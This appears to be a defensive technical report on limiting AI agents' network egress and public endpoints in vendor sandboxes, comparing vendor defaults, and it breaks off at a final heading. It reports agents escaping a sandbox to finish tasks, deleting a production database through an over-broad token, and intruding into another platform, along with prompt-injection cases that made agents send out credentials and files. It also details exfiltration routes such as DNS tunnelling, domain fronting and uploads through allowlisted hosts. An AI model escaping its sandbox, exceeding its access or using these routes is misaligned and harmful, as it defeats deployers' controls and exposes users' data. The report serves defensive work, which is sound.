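# Egress and Endpoint Containment for AI Agents in Vendor Sandboxes

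## What a vendor sandbox is and what can cross its boundary

A vendor sandbox is a restricted computing environment, rented from an outside company, where an AI agent's code runs. The vendor supplies the machines and the software that keeps one customer's code away from another's. The deployer, the organisation that runs the agent, sets the sandbox's options, including what the code may connect to and who may connect to it.

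*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) adopts the programmer Simon Willison's definition of an agent as a language model that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A program around the model, called the harness, sends it a list of messages that includes the task. The model replies with text that may include a tool call, such as a command to run or a file to read. The harness executes the call, adds the result to the list and sends the longer list back, until the model signals that it has finished or the harness reaches a step limit. An agent with access to a command line can install packages, write and run programs, query a database or start a web server. OpenAI's developer guide *Sandbox Agents* favours keeping the harness, billing, approvals and audit logs on the deployer's own infrastructure and sending only the commands and files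 into the sandbox.

### Why the code counts as untrusted

Having a person approve every command may not work in practice. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approved about 93% of permission prompts and paid less attention to each as the prompts piled up. Much agent-written code therefore runs without anyone reading it carefully.

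An agent can end up following instructions that a stranger planted in the web pages, bug reports or code it reads, an attack known as prompt injection. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), attributes the problem to language models having no built-in distinction between instructions and data. The NCSC likens a model to a "confusable deputy", a privileged program that a less privileged party can talk into acting on its behalf. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news outlet, quotes the NCSC's author as thinking it "very possible" that nobody will ever fully mitigate such attacks. Models do resist most of them. Anthropic reported that, on a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded in roughly 0.1% of single attempts, but in 5 to 6% of cases when the attacker could adapt over 100 attempts.

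Malicious instructions can also come through the user. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher emailed a colleague a harmless-looking prompt to paste into Claude Code. The prompt included a request, listed among routine steps, to send the colleague's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude complied in 24 of 25 runs. The model's defences depend on what the user wants, and here the user had pasted in the request. Anthropic concluded that only the environment could have stopped it, by blocking the outgoing traffic and restricting access to the credential files.

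An agent can also cross the boundary without an attacker. In April 2026 an agent on a routine task in the staging (pre-release) systems of the software company PocketOS deleted the company's production database, as Chandler reported in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (2026). According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, an access token with broad permissions let the agent cross from one environment into the other; a token limited to staging would have stopped it. The UK's AI Security Institute named accidental damage to infrastructure as its main current concern in *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* (August 2025), which describes software for testing agents safely. An agent can also deliberately go around a restriction to complete its task. Anthropic has seen Claude models escape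 a sandbox to complete an assignment, and expects more capable models to make fewer plain errors but find more unforeseen ways around restrictions.

Deployers want a limit in the environment because it works the same way whatever the cause of an agent's behavior. OpenAI's *The next evolution of the Agents SDK* (2026), which announces a toolkit for building agents, presents ready-made sandbox support as a way to spare developers from building this layer themselves. The toolkit supports seven vendors, namely Blaxel, Cloudflare, Daytona, E2B, Modal, Runloop and Vercel. Renting a sandbox is also cheap, because vendors can run many customers' workloads on shared hardware. *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020), a paper from the cloud company Amazon Web Services (AWS), reports that a server with a terabyte of memory could hold up to 8,000 of the smallest jobs that customers run on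 its Lambda service. Each job may belong to a different customer, so the isolation between them has to be strong.

### Three kinds of wall

Sandbox boundaries differ mainly in which kernel the code inside uses. The kernel is the core of an operating system. It controls memory, files and devices, and programs use system calls to request access to them. *SideKernel* (2026), a paper on sandboxes for coding agents, classifies sandboxes mainly by whether they share the host machine's kernel or have their own.

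An ordinary container shares the host's kernel, which gives each container a separate view of processes, files and network interfaces, limits its memory and processor time, and can block some system calls. This separates programs from one another, but untrusted code still calls the host's kernel directly. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), which proposes a security design for agents on the container platform Kubernetes, points out that a single vulnerability in that kernel is enough for code to escape. Blocking more system calls reduces the risk but breaks software that needs them. Agache and colleagues cite a finding that a typical Ubuntu Linux installation needs 224 system calls to run without problems.

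gVisor, which Google developed, puts a second layer in between. A program called the Sentry, which runs as an ordinary application on the host, reimplements the Linux system calls and answers the sandboxed code itself. It makes a restricted set of calls to the host's kernel when it needs something from the machine, and never passes a call straight through. To break out, an attacker would have to exploit both the Sentry and the host kernel, which share no code, according to gVisor's introduction for security researchers. Programs that make many system calls pay for this in speed.

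A microVM is a small virtual machine. The code gets its own complete Linux kernel, which is separated from the host's kernel by the processor's virtualisation hardware and a small program on the host called a virtual machine monitor. An attacker who fully controls the guest kernel is still confined to the virtual machine. Older virtual machines took seconds to start and needed a large monitor; QEMU, a common one, has more than 1.4 million lines of code. Firecracker, the best-known microVM monitor, was written by AWS in about 50,000 lines. It starts application code in under 125 milliseconds and adds less than 5 megabytes of memory per machine, so a vendor can run every job in its own microVM.

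Which of the two stronger barriers, gVisor or a microVM, is better remains in dispute, and each side has a product to defend. gVisor's *Security Model* warns against assuming that virtualisation hardware makes a system safer by itself, since the code that imitates hardware devices can be more complex than a system call. More importantly for a deployer, the document says that a program inside gVisor can make network connections, as it could in a standard container, and that someone has to apply network policy separately. The same is true of a microVM with a network connection.

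### Isolation and containment

Isolation means preventing sandboxed code from reaching the host machine or other customers' workloads. Containment means limiting an agent's effects to the systems the deployer intends it to touch.

Suppose an agent in a microVM is summarising a customer file, and a planted instruction leads it to post the file to a public website. The guest kernel is intact, the virtual machine monitor has worked as designed, and no other customer has lost anything. The isolation worked, but it did not restrict egress, which is network traffic that starts inside the sandbox and goes out. As Brandon Tuttle of the sandbox vendor Vercel writes in *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox* (2026), "Isolation without egress control contains the process, not its consequences." Vercel sells egress controls, but the argument does not depend on its product.

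Containment still needs isolation, because code that breaks through to the host can bypass a network filter. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* says that an agent that can alter files outside its own area could likewise escape and gain network access. Containment also needs limits on credentials, as the PocketOS case shows, because the deletion there was an authorised request.

### One request out

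The customer file in the example leaves in four steps.

1. **Name lookup.** The program has a name, such as files.example.com, and needs a numerical address. It asks a resolver, a server in the Domain Name System (DNS), which finds the address and returns it.
2. **Connection.** The program opens a connection to that address, on port 443 for encrypted web traffic.
3. **Handshake.** The two ends set up encryption under a protocol called TLS. The program's first message normally names the site it wants, in plain text, because one address often serves many sites. This field is the TLS server name (SNI in technical documents).
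4. **Request.** Through the encrypted channel the program sends the request itself: the path on the site, the headers, any password or key, and the file.

A vendor can enforce an allowlist at any of these steps, permitting listed destinations and refusing all others. The enforcement point is often a proxy, a server that makes connections on another program's behalf. It should be outside the sandbox, where the agent's code cannot switch it off.

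Filtering by address suits fixed infrastructure but works poorly for sites that share addresses or change them. Filtering by name also has gaps. The name lookup itself sends a message outside, and a filter that covers only web connections doesn't block it. *Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) cites a September 2026 OpenAI report of a research agent that used this gap to reach an outside chatbot through DNS. A permitted name may also resolve to an internal address, or its address may change between the check and the connection. Ghosh's open-source microVM sandbox gives the virtual machine no network card. A proxy on the host looks up each name once, refuses internal addresses, and connects to the exact address it checked.

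A proxy can read the server name without decrypting anything, which makes the name convenient for filtering. *TLS Encrypted Client Hello* (Rescorla, Oku and colleagues, March 2026) sets out an internet standard that hides it. The program encrypts the true name and sends an innocuous public one unencrypted, which protects privacy but makes filtering harder. Ghosh's proxy refuses such connections. The vendor Modal checks the public name against the allowlist and blocks the connection if the name isn't listed, according to Modal's *Networking and security*.

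A proxy that does not decrypt traffic can identify its destination, but after the handshake it cannot read the path, the headers or the file. Anthropic learned of the resulting risk from an outside researcher's report on Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, which runs code in a virtual machine on the user's computer. The allowlist had to include Anthropic's own service. A malicious document contained hidden instructions and an attacker's key to that service, and Claude uploaded the user's files to the attacker's account. The virtual machine was not breached and the proxy applied the allowlist correctly, but the assumption that a permitted destination is safe was wrong. Anthropic then added a proxy that decrypts this traffic and passes only requests with the session token issued to that virtual machine. The company now regards each allowlist entry as granting access to everything the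 destination can do.

An indirect path is a route out of the sandbox through a permitted service that has wider access of its own. For example, a package mirror, which supplies software libraries, may fetch material from elsewhere at its caller's request, and can then relay data to places the sandbox cannot reach.

### One request in

Connections can also start outside the sandbox. An agent that has built a web page may run a server in the sandbox so that a person can view the page in a browser. A server accepts requests at an endpoint, which is a network address. By default, a Modal sandbox accepts no incoming connections, so the deployer has to open a route, and Modal then provides a public web address for it. The browser looks up the name, connects, completes a TLS handshake and sends a request. Modal's systems forward the request to a numbered port inside the sandbox, and the agent's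 server responds.

Modal can check visitors' identity itself through connect tokens, which its systems verify before a request reaches the sandbox. It can also forward a port directly, for servers that handle authentication themselves. If the server behind a forwarded port requires no authentication and no other rule limits who may connect, anyone on the internet can use it, and the deployer has an exposed endpoint. A visitor to a static page can read its contents, but a visitor to a server that runs commands can control the sandbox and use whatever files, network access and credentials it holds. The server's replies also carry data out of the sandbox, and because the visitor opened the connection, a rule that covers only egress does not apply to those replies.

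### Credentials within reach

One important destination outside the internet is the metadata service that cloud machines commonly have. A machine can obtain its own credentials from this internal address. AWS's *Add defense in depth against open firewalls, reverse proxies, and SSRF vulnerabilities* explains that the company introduced its version so that customers would not have to write long-lived keys into their software. Any program on the machine can request temporary credentials, which carry all the permissions the customer has assigned to that machine. AWS's *Retrieve security credentials from instance metadata* warns that proxies and other services that make web requests on a caller's behalf could expose these credentials.

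In 2019 AWS added a version that requires a session token and by default keeps that token from leaving the machine. This helps against outsiders who relay requests through a misconfigured proxy. It helps much less against hostile code already running on the machine, because that code can open a session itself. For a sandbox, making the address unreachable from inside is a better control. Ghosh's proxy blocks the address even if a deployer allowlists it by mistake.

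Deployers also put credentials into sandboxes so that an agent can fetch private code or call a paid service. Any program in the sandbox can read a key stored there, and a copy of the key can still be used after the sandbox is gone. Tuttle describes Vercel's alternative, in which the firewall on the host adds the key to requests for one configured destination, so the key never enters the microVM. Claude Code's web version uses a similar proxy for code repositories, which also checks that the agent is writing to the right branch before attaching the real credential. These designs prevent theft of the key, but they prevent misuse only as far as the proxy or the key's own permissions limit what a request can do. PocketOS would still have lost its database if a proxy had supplied the over-broad token.

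Evidence on whether a particular sandbox contains its agent comes from vendor documentation, outside researchers' tests, incident reports (including those on the July 2026 intrusion by OpenAI's agents into the AI platform Hugging Face), internet scans and controlled experiments. The deployer can also inventory what its sandbox can reach and what can reach it, and run its own tests. Only tests in the deployer's environment can show how a control behaves there, because documentation describes only how it is meant to behave.

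## What vendors document about outbound traffic

Vendor documentation describes what a new sandbox can reach by default and which settings narrow that reach. Most of the large vendors start with open internet access. Modal lets a sandbox connect to any public IP address. E2B leaves internet access on until the deployer turns it off, and Vercel's *Sandbox firewall* gives "allow-all" as the default policy. Cloudflare's Sandbox product also starts open, according to *Handle outbound traffic*. These defaults let an agent install packages and fetch data without any setup, but a deployer who accepts them gets isolation with no limit on egress.

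Daytona sets default network access by billing tier, according to its *Network Limits (Firewall)*. Customers on Tiers 3 and 4 start with full access and can restrict each sandbox. Customers on Tiers 1 and 2 get restricted access, which they cannot change for an individual sandbox. Restricted sandboxes can still reach well over a hundred domains that Daytona calls essential services. These include package registries, code hosts and AI providers, but also general cloud storage, web-hosting platforms and the messaging service Telegram. Anyone can open an account on many of these services, so files can still be sent from a restricted sandbox to many outside destinations.

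Docker blocks outbound traffic by default in only one of its products. Docker's *Default security posture* states that Docker Sandboxes, which run on the deployer's own computer, block all web traffic unless a rule allows it. However, the user chooses the starting policy. *Policies* describes a prompt that offers Open (no restrictions), Balanced (a ready-made list of common development sites) and Locked Down (no traffic, even to the AI model's provider). In the August 2026 version of the prompt, shown in *Local policy*, the cursor is on Balanced. Docker also hosts sandboxes on its Agentic Platform, where the Open preset applies to every sandbox unless the customer changes the account's settings, according to *Network policies*.

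| Product | Documentation as of | Outbound default | Strictest setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modal | 23 November 2026 | Open | Drops all outbound traffic |
| E2B | 25 November 2026 | Open | Denies all addresses |
| Vercel Sandbox | 16 September 2026 | Open | Denies everything, including DNS |
| Cloudflare Sandbox | 28 August 2026 | Open | Denies everything except DNS through Cloudflare's servers |
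| Daytona, Tiers 1 and 2 | 5 November 2026 | Restricted to "essential services" | No setting for individual sandboxes |
| Daytona, Tiers 3 and 4 | 5 November 2026 | Open | Blocks all outbound traffic |
| Docker Sandboxes (local) | May 2026 | Denied unless a rule allows it; the user picks a preset at first start | Locked Down preset |
| Docker Agentic Platform (hosted) | 21 November 2026 | Open | Denies everything once the customer removes Open and all other allow rules; some older accounts differ |

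Tensorlake and Upstash, which also rent out sandboxes, leave outbound access on by default.

Vendors change these defaults, so the dates matter. In March 2026, Docker still let local sandboxes reach the internet and blocked only private networks, the local machine and metadata services. For the hosted platform, the October 2026 version of Docker's *Network policies* states that a sandbox with no allow rules can reach any destination that no rule denies. By 21 November, a sandbox with no allow rules could reach nothing. Accounts created before the change kept the open behaviour, so two customers with identical policies can now get opposite results.

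### Blocking everything

A full block drops all outgoing traffic, whatever the protocol, without needing to inspect it. Vendors differ mainly in how they handle DNS lookups. Vercel's block covers DNS. Tensorlake reports that in its own test, a sandbox with internet access off could not look up a name. Cloudflare still answers DNS queries, but only through its own servers, which it says prevents code from using arbitrary DNS servers to send data out. Code may still be able to send data out inside the names it looks up, because a resolver ordinarily passes a query about a domain to the server that the domain's owner runs, and Cloudflare does not mention filtering the names.

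Few agents can do all their work offline, so vendors let the deployer change the network policy while the sandbox runs. The deployer can leave the network open while packages install, then close it before any untrusted code starts. Modal applies policy changes at once and cuts established connections that the new policy forbids. But Modal can tighten an allowlist later only if the sandbox started with an allowlist of the same type, so the deployer has to plan ahead.

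### Allowing addresses

An address allowlist compares the destination IP address of each connection with a list of permitted ranges. It works for any protocol, encrypted or not, so it is the usual choice for databases and private networks. It does not inspect content and cannot distinguish between sites that share an address.

Address rules can also override stricter domain rules. Modal allows traffic that matches either its address list or its domain list. Vercel warns that code can connect directly to any address in a permitted range, bypassing the domain filter. A Vercel policy that lists only address ranges, even private ones, also leaves DNS unrestricted, so code in the sandbox can look up any domain and send data out through the lookups.

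Vendors also handle conflicting rules differently. If an address is on both the allow list and the deny list, E2B permits the connection, while Vercel and Docker refuse it. A policy copied from one vendor to another can therefore allow traffic its author meant to block, or the reverse.

### Filtering on the server name

A name filter checks the server name in the TLS handshake and lets permitted connections through without decrypting them, so it never reads the path, headers or body of a request.

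One of those unread headers, Host, also names a site, and a server that hosts many sites may use that name to choose which one responds. Vercel explains that a program can give a permitted name in the handshake and a different one in the Host header, a technique known as domain fronting. Many providers reject the mismatch, but if one does not, the request reaches a site that the deployer never allowed. Vercel recommends allowing narrow hostnames whose servers host nothing else, or having the firewall decrypt the request and overwrite the header. E2B gives a similar warning about content delivery networks and storage services.

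A program could also give a permitted domain name while connecting to an unrelated address. Modal prevents this by doing its own lookup of the name and ignoring the address the program chose.

Traffic without TLS has no TLS handshake to supply a server name. Modal blocks this traffic unless the destination is on the address list. Vercel requires an address rule for plain HTTP, but it can filter Postgres connections by name if they switch to TLS. E2B reads the Host header of plain HTTP on port 80 and the server name on port 443. On all other ports, it applies only address rules.

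Once a policy contains a domain, E2B also permits all traffic to 8.8.8.8, Google's public DNS server, even if the deployer adds that address to the deny list. The deployer can specify other DNS servers instead, and E2B says a resolver that the deployer runs is the safer choice. The deployer can also permit no DNS servers. Permitted sites still work in that case because E2B resolves their names itself, but the deployer has to write placeholder addresses for them into a file in the sandbox.

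Vendors differ in what a wildcard domain covers. On Modal and Daytona, `*.example.com` covers `example.com` and all its subdomains. On Vercel and E2B, it covers the subdomains but not `example.com` itself. Docker's hosted platform also excludes `example.com`, and covers only one level of subdomain.

### Decrypting the traffic

A decrypting proxy terminates the program's TLS connection, reads the request, and opens a second encrypted connection to the destination. This requires the sandbox to trust certificates that the proxy issues. Cloudflare's *Secure credential injection and dynamic egress policies for Sandboxes* describes creating a separate certificate authority for each sandbox and keeping its private key outside the sandbox. The proxy can then apply rules to the method, path, headers and body, for instance by allowing only requests to fetch a page.

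Vendors differ in how much outbound traffic they decrypt. Daytona decrypts traffic to every permitted site if a sandbox starts with a domain allowlist, while Vercel decrypts only traffic to domains with rules that require it. Cloudflare's Sandbox intercepts HTTPS by default, but its Containers product does so only if the deployer turns interception on, according to the Containers edition of Cloudflare's *Handle outbound traffic*.

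The method does not work with every program or protocol. Programs that accept only one certificate, or that carry their own list of trusted authorities, reject the proxy's certificate until someone reconfigures them, and some cannot work through the proxy at all. The proxy can read plain HTTP directly because it needs no decryption, but Cloudflare's handlers (the deployer's own filtering code) receive traffic only on ports 80 and 443. Cloudflare denies traffic on other ports if the deployer has switched internet access off.

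On Vercel, a rule may match only certain requests to a permitted domain, such as POST requests to one path. All other requests to that domain go straight to the destination, though a deployer might expect Vercel to refuse them. To block these requests, the deployer has to add a final rule that rejects whatever the earlier rules did not handle.

### A worked example on Modal

Suppose a deployer runs a coding agent on Modal with no address allowlist and sets the domain allowlist, which is still in beta, to the two entries in Modal's example, `api.openai.com` and `*.github.com`.

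| What a program in the sandbox tries | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| HTTPS request to api.github.com | Passes | The server name matches the wildcard |
| HTTPS request to github.com | Passes | Modal's wildcard includes the parent domain |
| HTTPS request to files.example.com | Refused | The name is not on the list |
| HTTPS request to evilgithub.com | Refused | The name only ends in the same letters |
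| Plain HTTP request to github.com | Refused | There is no TLS handshake to check |
| SSH connection to github.com | Refused | SSH does not use TLS |
| Upload of a customer file to a stranger's account on github.com | Passes | The server name is github.com |

The upload passes because Modal decides whether to allow the connection before the program sends the file. The program opens a TLS connection and names github.com. Modal finds the name on the allowlist, looks up the address and makes the connection. The program then sends the path, the account key and the file, all encrypted. A legitimate upload of the agent's own work would begin with the same handshake. Anthropic's Cowork product had the same weakness when an attacker's key allowed data to leave through a permitted service.

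Stopping the upload requires either a control that can read the request or an allowlist that excludes every site that accepts uploads from the public. Modal has an experimental option that sends HTTPS traffic through a second container, called a sidecar, for inspection. When it is on, the sidecar's egress rules replace Modal's own controls on port 443, including the address allowlist. A deployer who adds the sidecar has to set those rules too, or outbound traffic may be less restricted than before.

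### Allowlists that a program can ignore

A proxy can filter only the traffic that reaches it. According to Tuttle, the host on Vercel redirects outgoing TCP connections and DNS queries through the firewall, so the program cannot opt out. Other products rely on the program to send its traffic to the proxy.

Union.ai, a platform for data and AI workflows, blocks all outbound traffic from its sandboxes by default, according to its guide to sandbox *Networking*. In allowlist mode, it starts two proxies and records their addresses in environment variables that most network software reads. Package installers and similar tools then send their traffic through the proxies, but code that opens its own connection ignores the variables and is not filtered. Union.ai describes its lists as being "for convenience under trust, not adversarial isolation". Its ready-made list of metadata service addresses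 also stops only programs that use the proxies. For untrusted code, which includes an agent's code, Union.ai advises keeping the network blocked and copying in the necessary data beforehand.

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, also uses proxy variables in Hawk, its platform for running evaluations. In Hawk, however, a program that ignores these variables cannot reach any of the permitted sites. METR's *Sandbox Network Isolation* describes a network that denies traffic by default, where an unconfigured sandbox can reach only the cluster's DNS service and the other containers of its own task.

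At Hawk's standard level, each task's author decides what network access it gets. At the strict level, whoever launches the evaluation names the permitted hosts, and Hawk refuses any task that asks for internet access if the launcher has named none. Where METR's proxy is in use, it accepts only GET, HEAD and OPTIONS requests to an ordinary permitted host, all meant for fetching information, with at most one byte of content per request. On GitHub and two similar sites, it also allows an agent to clone a repository but not to push changes. These rules would block the upload in the Modal example. Regardless of a task's settings, Hawk blocks the metadata service and the main internal network around the sandbox.

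METR says that this design's limit on request methods does not restrict what data a path, query or header can carry out, or what a site does when it receives a GET request. Hawk can also run sandboxes in isolated virtual machines with a different proxy, but METR warns that data can still leave that setup through an upload to a permitted host other than GitHub, such as a package index. At the standard level, many tasks run in ordinary containers that share the host's kernel unless someone requests a stronger barrier.

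These protections apply only to Hawk's own Kubernetes sandboxes. If an evaluation runs on Modal or another provider, that provider's settings apply, and METR tells users to verify the isolation before relying on it.

The AI company Reflection built its egress control for training. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that attempted tasks more than 100 million times over four weeks. Reflection worried that unrestricted agents could harm outside systems, even if only through the volume of their requests, and could find ways to score well without doing the tasks as intended.

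Reflection therefore enforces network policy separately from isolation. A component attached to each sandbox receives every packet and opens a new outgoing connection only for traffic the policy allows. It works the same way whether the sandbox uses gVisor or a microVM. Permitted traffic then goes through a tunnel, labelled with the sandbox's identity, to an egress service shared by the whole cluster. That service caches common downloads and logs requests by sandbox, so staff can trace a request to the agent that made it.

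The policy can also redirect software package requests to internal mirrors or fixed snapshots, which reduces the need to reach public registries. A mirror with broad network access could still give agents an indirect path out.

### Adding credentials at the proxy

Vercel, E2B, Cloudflare, Daytona and Docker can use a proxy outside the sandbox to add a key to an agent's requests, so the agent never holds the key. The proxy has to change the request to do this, so this method does not work for traffic the proxy only forwards. For example, E2B adds nothing to plain HTTP requests, and Vercel cannot add credentials to Postgres connections.

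According to Daytona's *Isolation*, the program receives a placeholder instead of the real key and uses it as it would the key. The proxy substitutes the real key only in requests to hosts that the deployer has listed for that key. Cloudflare's handlers can look up a different key for each sandbox, so a deployer with many customers can give each sandbox only its own customer's access.

The rule that attaches the key has to be narrow. E2B warns that with a wildcard as broad as `*.com`, its proxy would send the key to every matching site the sandbox contacts. METR points out that some services repeat a request's headers in their reply, which would expose the key to the agent, so the rule should name the exact paths that may receive the key.

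Adding keys at the proxy does not restrict where data can go. On Vercel, a request that matches no credential rule still reaches the permitted domain, without the key. The agent can also use its own key. Hawk's proxy replaces the standard authorisation header, but METR notes that a key in another header or in the query still reaches the service. To confine an agent to one account, a deployer therefore needs a proxy that rejects every other credential, as Anthropic's proxy now does for the company's own service.

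### From documentation to a running sandbox

Documentation is good evidence of what a vendor intends and of its defaults on a given date. It is especially credible where a vendor admits a weakness it has no reason to invent, as E2B does with its DNS exception and Vercel does with the Host header. It cannot show that a control is in force in a particular sandbox. Tuttle mentions security research that found an empty allowlist that let traffic through, and a case where a policy engine and a proxy interpreted the same hostname differently.

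A restriction can disappear in ordinary use even when the software works as documented. An Upstash sandbox restored from a snapshot does not inherit the original's network policy, so the deployer has to supply it again. On E2B, an update replaces the whole outbound policy, and an empty update removes every allow and deny rule. Vercel applies a change to the running session before saving it for future ones. If the save fails, the running session can keep the new policy while later sessions start with the old one.

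METR does not yet run an automatic escape test before an evaluation. It advises users to generate the final configuration before a sensitive run and check that it permits only the destinations they intend. This check catches mistakes in the settings, but finding faults in the software that enforces them requires live traffic.

E2B's firewall has to accept a connection before it can decide whether to allow the destination, so a blocked connection can look open from inside the sandbox. A simple test would wrongly report that the block had failed. When checking a block, E2B advises looking for a reply from the destination, such as a completed TLS handshake or an HTTP status code.

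## What vendors document about public endpoints

Egress settings control only outbound connections. Inbound access to a sandbox depends on whether a service has a public address and what credentials a caller must present. A service in a vendor's cloud becomes reachable from outside in three ways: the deployer forwards a port, the vendor automatically gives every sandbox an address, or the deployer publishes a web application that starts sandboxes on request.

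### Forwarded ports and automatic addresses

When a vendor uses forwarded ports, nothing in the sandbox is reachable until the deployer opens a port. Modal works this way and calls each route a tunnel. Vercel gives each port the deployer lists its own public domain. On the hosting platform Porter, a sandbox with no listed port exposes nothing, and the cluster's settings determine whether a listed port gets a public address. Deno, the company behind a JavaScript runtime, lets the deployer's code open a port with a single call. Deno's *Expose HTTP* warns in capital letters that this call makes the service public without authentication.

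Tensorlake gives every running sandbox a public address, according to its *Networking* page. The plain address leads to the management interface, which always requires Tensorlake credentials. Tensorlake forwards requests to other ports only if the deployer has listed them, and it checks credentials there too unless the deployer turns the check off.

E2B also gives every sandbox a public address, but it has no list of ports to open. E2B's *Public URL* warns that anyone with a service's address can reach it if it is listening on a port, unless the deployer restricts access. An agent that starts a web server in a sandbox without such restrictions therefore makes it public, even if the deployer doesn't know. On Modal or Tensorlake, the server would stay unreachable until someone opened its port.

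The risk is greatest with E2B's Code Interpreter, a server that executes the code it receives. If public access is on, anyone who learns its port's address can run programs and read files in the sandbox, according to E2B's *Restrict public access*. The address includes the port number, so a deployer who shares a link to one service should assume that the recipient can find the others.

### An application in front of the sandbox

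A sandbox can accept no connections from the internet and still run code for anyone. This happens when the deployer publishes an application that works as follows:

1. A visitor sends code to the application, which has its own public address.
2. The application uses the deployer's credentials to request a sandbox from the vendor.
3. The application runs the visitor's code in the sandbox.
4. The application collects the output and returns it to the visitor.

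A visitor to the application never connects to the sandbox directly, so the sandbox's rules on incoming connections do not apply. Modal's inbound allowlist, for example, covers tunnels and connect tokens. E2B can require a token for every request to a sandbox, but its software adds that token automatically when the application runs code. The vendor sees an authorised customer using their own sandbox. A deployer who checks only the sandbox's settings will find no open port, even though strangers can use the sandbox through the application.

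In the July 2026 intrusion, OpenAI's agents used a customer's unauthenticated application on Modal as a launchpad. Such an application could be a Web Function, which is customer code that runs when a web request arrives. Web Functions are public unless the deployer turns on authentication, according to Modal's *Proxy Tokens*. Two other Modal products, Servers and Endpoints, require a token unless the deployer opts out. After the intrusion, Modal's *A note on the Hugging Face agent incident* described exposing sandboxes to unauthenticated traffic as "never the default". That is accurate for direct connections to a sandbox, but a Web Function that starts sandboxes for its visitors accepts unauthenticated requests by default.

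Cloudflare's preview addresses also route requests through the deployer's program, called a Worker, before they reach the sandbox. The Worker chooses a sandbox by name, and Cloudflare's *Sandbox security* warns that this name does not show who sent the request. The Worker should authenticate the caller and derive the sandbox name from the caller's identity, or one user may receive another's files. The examples in Cloudflare's how-to guides take the name from the web address to keep the code short, so a deployer who copies them still has to add this check.

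### Defaults compared

| Product | What callers can reach by default | Token required by default |
|---|---|---|
| Modal Sandboxes | Nothing | Yes for connect tokens; no for forwarded ports |
| Modal Servers and Endpoints | The service | Yes |
| Modal Web Functions | The function | No |
| Tensorlake | The management interface; other ports once listed | Yes |
| E2B, projects created since 30 October 2026 | Any port with a listening service | Yes |
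| E2B, older projects with no saved setting | Any port with a listening service | No |
| Daytona | Any port with a listening web service | Yes, unless the deployer marks the sandbox public |
| Cloudflare Sandbox | Nothing until the deployer exposes a port | A token forms part of the address |
| Deno | Nothing until the deployer exposes a port | No |

Under E2B's October change, older projects keep their existing default, and running, resumed and forked sandboxes keep the setting they started with. E2B's *Internet access* lists public access among the options that only apply at creation, so a deployer cannot make an existing sandbox private.

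Older versions of E2B's Python SDK, the library a deployer's programs use to control sandboxes, can also override a private default. These versions request public access if the deployer sets another network option without specifying whether access is public. A call that restricts egress could therefore open the sandbox to incoming requests. Version 2.60.0 fixes this, and explicitly requesting private access avoids it in any version.

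Tensorlake's command-line tool has a similar pitfall, because the command that exposes a port also turns off authentication. The API lets the deployer choose whether to require it. The authentication setting covers all of a sandbox's listed ports, so a deployer cannot require authentication on one port and leave another public.

### Tokens and secret links

An access token shows that the caller has a secret, but not who the caller is. If the token is part of the address, anyone who obtains the link can get in, whereas a token sent in a request header keeps out people who have only the address. E2B advises treating a public address like a credential because it can leak through a shared link, a log or a web archive.

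Daytona's *Preview* describes a standard token and a signed link. The standard token goes in a header and covers the whole sandbox. It works until the sandbox stops, and the deployer cannot revoke it. A signed link contains its own token, which covers one port. The deployer can revoke this token, which expires after 60 seconds by default and after 24 hours at most. Daytona recommends the standard token for the deployer's own programs and signed links for sharing. People who open a preview in a browser for the first time see a warning page, but it does not control access because a caller can skip it by adding a header.

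Cloudflare puts a random 16-character token in each preview address. A deployer who wants a stable address can choose the token, which may be as short as one character. The example in Cloudflare's *Preview URLs*, `api_v1`, would be far easier to guess than a random string. Cloudflare suggests adding authentication in the application as a second layer. Its quick tunnels, meant for fast previews, have no protection beyond a random address.

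Modal's connect tokens can also identify the calling user to the application. The deployer attaches a user identifier when creating the token, and Modal passes the identifier to the server in a header that the caller cannot forge. The server can then give each user different permissions.

### Address allowlists and expiry

An inbound allowlist of IP addresses suits a service that only one office or server uses, but not a public demonstration. On Modal, the list applies to encrypted tunnels and connect tokens. Unencrypted tunnels accept connections from any address even when a list is set, so a deployer who needs the restriction must use an encrypted port. Modal also does not allow an inbound list together with its full network block, so a deployer who wants to limit both directions has to restrict egress with outbound allowlists.

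Expiry limits how long a forgotten service stays reachable. A Vercel sandbox stops after five minutes by default, according to Vercel's *Understanding Sandboxes*, although the deployer can extend this. On some platforms, a stranger's request can restart a stopped or paused sandbox. Tensorlake by default wakes a suspended named sandbox when a request arrives for an exposed port, and E2B can also resume a paused sandbox when it receives a request. To take such a service offline, the deployer has to turn off automatic resumption or delete the sandbox. Expiry gives little protection when visitors reach the sandbox through an application, because the application can start a new sandbox for the next visitor.

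### How vendors divide the duties

Vendors generally take responsibility for the platform and its isolation, and leave the application and its access rules to the deployer. Modal requires customers to "decide which endpoints you expose and how they are authenticated". They must also run untrusted code, including code from language models, in the products Modal provides for it. Modal expects them to restrict that code's egress, set resource limits and timeouts, and keep credentials away from it. An earlier version of Modal's security page listed customer duties for backups, recovery, availability and data protection, but not for endpoints.

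Vercel's *Shared Responsibility Model* makes customers responsible for their application's authentication and for the cost of malicious traffic. An earlier version of Cloudflare's security page lists sandbox escapes, access between sandboxes and resource exhaustion as threats its software protects against, and leaves authentication, input checks and rate limits to the customer.

Deployers are also mainly responsible for noticing exposed endpoints. Modal monitors its platform and tells customers to monitor their applications. Vercel handles incidents in its own infrastructure and leaves customers to handle those that arise from their code and configuration. The platform may show no fault when strangers use an open application the way its owner built it to work.

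These pages are good evidence of what each vendor commits to do, and a deployer should read them before publishing anything. They are weaker evidence of who is to blame after an incident, because each vendor wrote its own division of responsibility and chose its customers' default settings.

### Who should have to act

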